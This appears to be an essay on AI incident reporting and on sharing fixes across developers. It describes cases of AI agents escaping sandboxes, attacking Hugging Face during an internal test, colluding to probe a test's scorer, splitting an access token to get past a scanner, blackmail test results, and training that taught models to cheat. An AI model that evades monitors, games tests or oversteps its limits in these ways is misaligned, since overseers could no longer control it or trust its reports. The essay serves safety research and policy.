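| Cover training, testing and internal use | OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test |
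| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Outsiders investigated the breach because OpenAI agreed to let them |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose model was responsible |
| Specify which data developers must keep | OpenAI erased an earlier message board on July 6 when it replaced the affected software |
| Try out safe harbors for early, candid reports | California's attorney general opened an investigation after OpenAI's disclosure |
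| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI had no routine duty to tell rivals what it had learned |

The near-miss recommendation would bring in the most new information, and probably the most paperwork. Mills's sources counted tens of thousands of problematic episodes at the leading companies. If 20,000 of them needed a report and each report took an hour, one full-time employee would need about ten years to write them all. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report most incidents periodically and combine similar cases. When a full report would interfere with the response to an incident, the company would send a brief notice first. Totals alone would not be enough to match failures between companies, so a sensible compromise would be to report a count for each failure mode, the number of runs, and two or three cases in full.

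Companies also object that reports expose trade secrets and help attackers. OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and publishing the method before the flaw was fixed would have helped criminals do the same. Regulators can limit both risks by controlling who sees a report and when. But secrecy can go too far. Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws that stop officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, since a state agency may have neither the expertise nor the authority to act on it.

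Liability is the most difficult objection. A company that reports a failure gives regulators and plaintiffs a reason to investigate, while one that says nothing may escape attention. An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, recommended safe harbors that protect developers from liability arising from their participation in a reporting system. If a safe harbor covers the underlying conduct, a careless company could avoid a lawsuit by reporting the failure. A narrower version would stop anyone from using the report itself as evidence but leave them free to prove the same facts in other ways. That would harm victims less, but it would also give a company worried about liability less reason to come forward. GovAI recommends a pilot, which seems right given how little anyone knows about how AI developers would respond.

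### The comparison with aviation

People who favor safe harbors often point to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential reports of errors and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others in the United States since 1976. The reports go to NASA, which cannot punish anyone and removes the names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended license. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

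*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) looks at nine safety-critical industries for lessons and examines, among other choices, whether a regulator or another agency should run the reporting system. NASA's role in aviation reporting suggests that an agency other than the regulator should handle voluntary reports, since people will admit more to a body that has no power over them.

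The comparison with aviation fails in at least two ways. An anonymous report is hard to trace to one of hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so rivals could probably identify the source of any detailed report. Voluntary reporting also depends on people noticing the failure. Pilots usually know when they have nearly hit another plane, but Anthropic did not know about its models' intrusions for up to seven months and would have had nothing to report during that time.

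The offer of leniency also works because regulators can take away a pilot's license. An AI developer has little reason to give up information for immunity when the maximum penalty is $1 million, under a law whose threshold it rarely meets. Aviation also doesn't rely on confidential reports for crashes, which government investigators examine with the power to demand evidence. Copying only aviation's voluntary reporting would leave AI without a similar way to investigate the worst events.

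### Open models and smaller deployers

The American laws concentrate on companies that train very large models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this misses much of the danger. RAISE defines a frontier model by the money and computing power used to train it, but an agent built on a small model can do harm if it has broad permissions and little supervision. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

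Open models also deprive developers of information that these laws rely on. A company can see what went wrong when a hospital uses its chatbot over the internet. But if the hospital runs an open model on its own computers, the developer sees nothing, and only the hospital can report the failure. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the model's developer to the organization that uses it.

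This is a strong argument for anyone interested in recurring failures, because one open model may be used in hundreds of products whose makers don't know of each other. But a small clinic can't analyze a model's reasoning or trace a root cause, and a duty designed for OpenAI would overwhelm it. Matias and Zhang propose infrastructure that makes reporting easier. A small deployer could be required only to name the model and version, describe what happened, and keep the logs for someone better equipped to read them.

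Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favored a mix of mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. California already accepts reports from members of the public, but a user who suspects a chatbot has a fault will rarely know whether the fault counts as a critical safety incident.

### METR's investigations

Company reports contain only what the companies noticed and chose to include, so an outside investigator can add a lot. METR has done more of this work than anyone else. Its largest published incident investigation is by Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026.

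Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking for information about how the test's scorer worked more than for the answers themselves. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. The test's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of its targets. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. AISI separately came to suspect much the same after its own incident, and any developer could check its tests for impossible tasks.

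The investigation also shows how much findings depend on access to data. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators received a broader set of 1,196 only on their third visit, and they revised the report significantly as the data improved. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

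The investigators had so much material that they had to rely on AI agents to read most of it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they made errors that the investigators took some time to catch. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. Using another developer's model for part of the reading would be an obvious check.

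OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked, how the behavior arose in training, or whether it was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents. Other developers would most need to know the last two. The study period began on June 26, although OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May.

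METR's terms have differed from one engagement to the next.

| Subject | Access | Company's power over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Hugging Face breach (August) | About 1,300 transcripts and interviews with staff | Could redact non-public information | Some figures, details of the main model's training and most direct quotations from agents' reasoning |
| Anthropic's risk report (October) | The internal report only | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
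| AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research (November) | Extensive | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The second row comes from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and the third from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The November assessment did not concern an incident, but it shows that wide access doesn't guarantee that the public or another developer will see the evidence. METR was at least free to say that Anthropic had removed important material.

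Investigators who need a company's invitation also have to consider whether their report will discourage future invitations. Wijk and colleagues write that concern about discouraging companies from letting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A legal right to investigate, as GovAI recommends, would remove most of that pressure.

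Anthropic has since offered broader terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. For the separate inquiry into its four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic agreed to let METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Because METR can look beyond the known incidents, it could examine whether the attacks belonged to a wider pattern, a question that OpenAI's terms excluded.

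## Fixing a shared failure compared with patching one system

Other developers benefit from an investigation like METR's only if it helps them repair their own systems. The case for testing many systems together therefore rests on four premises:

1. Failures recur across AI systems.
2. Tests can find them before they cause serious harm.
3. A repair aimed at the common cause works in more than one system.
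4. The gain exceeds the cost.

Sycophancy and cheating are evidence for the first premise, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that the second holds only sometimes. Researchers have tested the last two premises much less, and the case for both is weaker because patching one system at a time works fairly well.

### Eight weeks of patching one system

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, recorded 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent. The agent ran about 40 scheduled jobs on language models from eight providers and sent its owner summaries and alerts. In every incident, something went wrong while the automated checks reported that all was well. In one, a logging mistake put error messages into a file where a language model expected notes. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent it to the owner. (This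 was before the real breach in July.)

Wu added new checks after each incident and later audited 15 of the incidents.

| Finding | Incidents (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Earlier checks could have caught it fully | 0 |
| Earlier checks could have given partial warning | 2 |
| Nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem | 12 |
| New checks block a repeat, at least by half | 13 |

The last row is the 87% that Wu reports for blocking repeats. With so few incidents, the 95% interval runs from 62% to 96%.

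The 0% in the first row is little evidence of how much the checks prevented, because Wu studied only failures that had reached real use unnoticed, which excludes any that the checks stopped. The weakness of the 87% is that Wu and an AI assistant judged their own work. They did test new checks by putting the fault back, and one such test revealed that 67 older checks had been running no code for months.

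Many of the new checks were also broader than a patch, and in this system they worked better than one-off repairs. Wu repaired a missing line in one script, and two days later an automated tool made the same mistake in eight others. Wu then wrote scanners that search all the code for a given kind of mistake. By the end of the study, no mistake covered by a scanner had come back, and every mistake that did come back had received only a one-off repair.

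Wu expects similar long-running agents to have the same kinds of failure, but doesn't expect the percentages to carry over. The study covers one computer and one unusually attentive owner, who found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the agent's output. Most of the faults were in ordinary software, which an engineer can search line by line, but nobody can find a model's bad habits by searching its weights that way.

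### Turning an incident into a test

Researchers turn an incident into a test by keeping the features that allowed the failure and replacing the real targets with simulated ones. Anthropic did this with its own hacking incidents and those of AISI and OpenAI. In the main scenario, a model has to find a hidden piece of data, but the only solution is outside the limits of the exercise. A second set of scenarios moves the problem to ordinary programming and data work, where the model can't finish without breaking out of its sandbox.

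| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Severely harmful actions included planting a backdoored software package and breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But the four oldest models ranged from 21% to 39%, so the results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 look more like a return to normal after one unusually bad model than a breakthrough. The escape attempts show a clearer improvement.

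Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates. The auditor model was trying to provoke harm, which probably raised the rates. In every harmful run, the tested model also correctly described the situation as at least partly fake.

In its simulation of OpenAI's incident, Anthropic made the break-in easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of the eight models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. This makes learned cheating a plausible common cause, since any developer can accidentally train on badly scored tasks, but it doesn't show that cheating caused OpenAI's incident.

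An easier method is to give a model another model's transcript, cut off just before the harm, and see what it does next. When the transcript came from Mythos 5's attack, Mythos 5 itself held back in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. But Opus 5 almost never held back when it continued the internal research model's transcript, so a model that passes a test based on one incident may still fail a test based on another.

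All these results are for Claude models. Other developers could run the same scenarios, as outsiders have done with those from *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's original blackmail study. Its code is public, and *From 8B to Frontier* reports that outsiders have since used it on 22 models. They had earlier found that permissive instructions raised the blackmail rate of one small model, Ministral 8B, from 18% to 68%. A company using that model could act on this result without waiting for its developer.

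### The search for a root cause

Anthropic also looked for the origin of Mythos 5's habit of explaining away evidence that its targets were real. Staff used language models to search the training runs of five models. Milder forms of this biased reasoning, such as deciding that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes. If training had rewarded the habit, the rate would probably have risen during training, but it did not.

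The behavior closest to the incident appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. In these, the model did something reckless or dishonest, such as guessing passwords, and justified it on the grounds that the website was simulated. Many of the tasks were faulty and had no proper solution. Mythos 5 may have learned from these episodes that such behavior is acceptable when a setting looks fake, but Anthropic could not establish this and found no single root cause.

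Anthropic now calls it a mistake to have removed training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, a decision that probably made things worse. An early version of Mythos 5 had trained on these exercises, but Anthropic suspected that they made the model lazy and trained a second version without them. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

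The two versions also differed in how training treated unnecessary questions to the user, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the exercises. A later experiment, in which extra exercises of this kind reduced biased reasoning, is better evidence. It also shows that a repair can work before anyone understands the cause. But until Anthropic knows the cause, it can't tell other developers whether their models need the same repair.

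### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI described going through a similar cycle with the model for long tasks that it had paused during internal use. In one internal test, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so it could post to GitHub, where earlier models had given up. On another occasion, a scanner blocked the model for using an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran.

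Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. Its new monitor can also pause a session. When staff replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior. OpenAI judged the missed cases to be minor, although one was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if the command had not timed out.

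OpenAI says that better results on the new tests led to safer behavior in real use, but it gives no rates, so outsiders can't judge how strong the link is or which repair helped most.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI treated the symptoms. He argues that the model's goals override its instructions, and that a monitor catches attempts to break those instructions without removing the motive. The token case supports his objection, because the model openly said it was getting around the scanner, so forgetfulness can't explain what it did. OpenAI would reply that it never relied on one repair, and that a monitor that stops a harmful action is valuable whatever the motive. But other developers who copied only the monitor would still have to deal with the motive in their own models.

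### Whether repairs carry over

The most direct evidence on the third premise comes from inoculation prompting. A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can become dishonest or harmful in unrelated situations. With inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in those tasks, so that it doesn't associate cheating with bad behavior in general. Anthropic researchers found that this prevented the wider harm.

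Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got the same result with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Their inoculated models still cheated, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which tested two of Alibaba's Qwen models, the cheating itself almost disappeared once the researchers removed the training prompt. Jose and Stastny mention that another team found no measurable benefit.

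So the same repair has worked in models from at least three developers, though not every time. In all these experiments, the researchers created the failure on purpose. None of the experiments tested one repair on two commercial models that had developed the same failure on their own.

Some repairs can be transferred directly from one model to another. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained a small add-on for a base model, then attached it to the finished version of the same model, where it improved resistance to jailbreaks without further training. This could help the makers of many products built on one open model, but it would not help a rival whose network has a different structure.

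### Passing the test without fixing the failure

Claude models since Opus 4.5 have had a blackmail rate of 0% on the 2025 tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the original failure mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Other developers' models failed the same tests, so their safety training may have had the same gap.

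Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training data on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it then chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | — | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with the AI behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
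| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows have nearly the same score, but the model trained on giving advice did better on a separate, broader assessment. Training on near-copies can therefore remove the warning sign while leaving much of the problem in place.

This may have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but Lynch and colleagues report that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognizing a test. Repeating that experiment on Opus 4.5, which was not trained on near-copies, would show whether the broader repair is more robust.

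The four failures that Lynch and colleagues found in newer models show that repairing the blackmail scenarios left others open.

Developers can guard against false success by training on one kind of material and testing on another, as Kutasov and colleagues did with the advice. They also need to test again after any further training. Jose and Stastny tried a second repair, training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as acceptable. The model seemed to accept this, even under hostile questioning. But once it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents.

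### Shared repairs and new weaknesses

If every developer adopts the same fix, all their systems may develop the same side effect. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short set of principles (character training). They then rewarded the model for breaking those principles, to imitate a developer who makes mistakes in later training.

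The character training delayed the damage but did not prevent it. Halfway through the later training, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of dangerous requests disguised as math problems, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end, the two rates were about equal. But before 92% of its harmful answers, the character-trained model reasoned that its rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. On coding tasks, monitors also caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating.

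Mythos 5's excuses misled one of Anthropic's monitors in much the same way. If ten developers used character training and each had some faulty training tasks, their monitors might become less reliable together.

The experiment also partly tests whether Anthropic's approach works on another company's model, and the result is discouraging. On the 2025 misalignment tests, two of the three character-trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third did so about as often. However, the principles were only five short rules, one of which was a preference for certain cheeses, so a fuller set might have worked better.

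Shared repairs can go wrong in ordinary software too. Wu gave 20 scripts a common helper for retrying failed commands, and the helper silently stopped the scripts partway through.

Developers can limit this risk by sharing the test and what they know about the cause, but building their own repairs. Those repairs would be less likely to fail together, although the N-version experiments suggest that developers working independently still make some of the same mistakes. If developers do share a repair, one of them can try it first and check whether its own monitors still work.

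### Local causes and developers who don't act

Some failures have causes that no other company shares. The early version of Opus 4.6 kept attacking partly because Anthropic's command for giving up was broken, and repairing it would not help a rival. Kutasov and colleagues caution that even their general methods may depend on details of Anthropic's training that they haven't documented.

This is a good reason not to copy repairs blindly, but a weaker objection to sharing tests. Although the broken command was specific to Anthropic, any company's agent may end up unable to quit. A developer can run the scenario on its own model and change nothing if the model behaves well.

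A harder objection to answer is that developers may know about a failure and not act. Anthropic already had the exercises and the slightly worse test scores when it chose the more usable version of Mythos 5. A warning from another company might not have changed that decision, because users' preferences would have been the same.

A rival's failure can change what a company tests for, even when no law requires it. Anthropic, for example, has made its rebuilt scenarios, including the one based on OpenAI's incident, a standard part of testing before release. This does not show whether a bad result would delay a release. Publishing results under each model's name would put more pressure on developers, as would the checks on repair plans that GovAI recommends.

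### When sharing a repair is worth the cost

The fourth premise depends largely on how often a repair carries over. Suppose ten developers have the same failure, and each would need 100 working days to repair it alone, or 1,000 days in total. Instead, one of them does the work and shares it, which costs everyone together another 90 days of coordination. Each of the other nine spends 30 days adapting and testing the repair, and those for whom it fails then spend the full 100 days on their own. If q is the share of the nine for whom it works, the total is:

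100 + 90 + 9 × (30 + 100 × (1 − q)) = 1,360 − 900q

Sharing saves time only if q is above 40%. At 80% the total is 640 days, and at 20% it is 1,180, which is longer than working separately would take. These totals leave out the harm an earlier repair might prevent and the harm a shared side effect might cause, and either could matter more than the staff time.

Nobody has measured q for commercial models. Developers could do so by choosing a few dozen failures that several of their models share and running the same tests for each failure. For a random half of the failures, they would also exchange what they know about the cause and the repair. After a few months, an outside group would use new, private scenarios to check which failures remained and whether new ones had appeared. This would allow a direct comparison of joint repair with separate patching, which no incident or experiment has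 provided so far.
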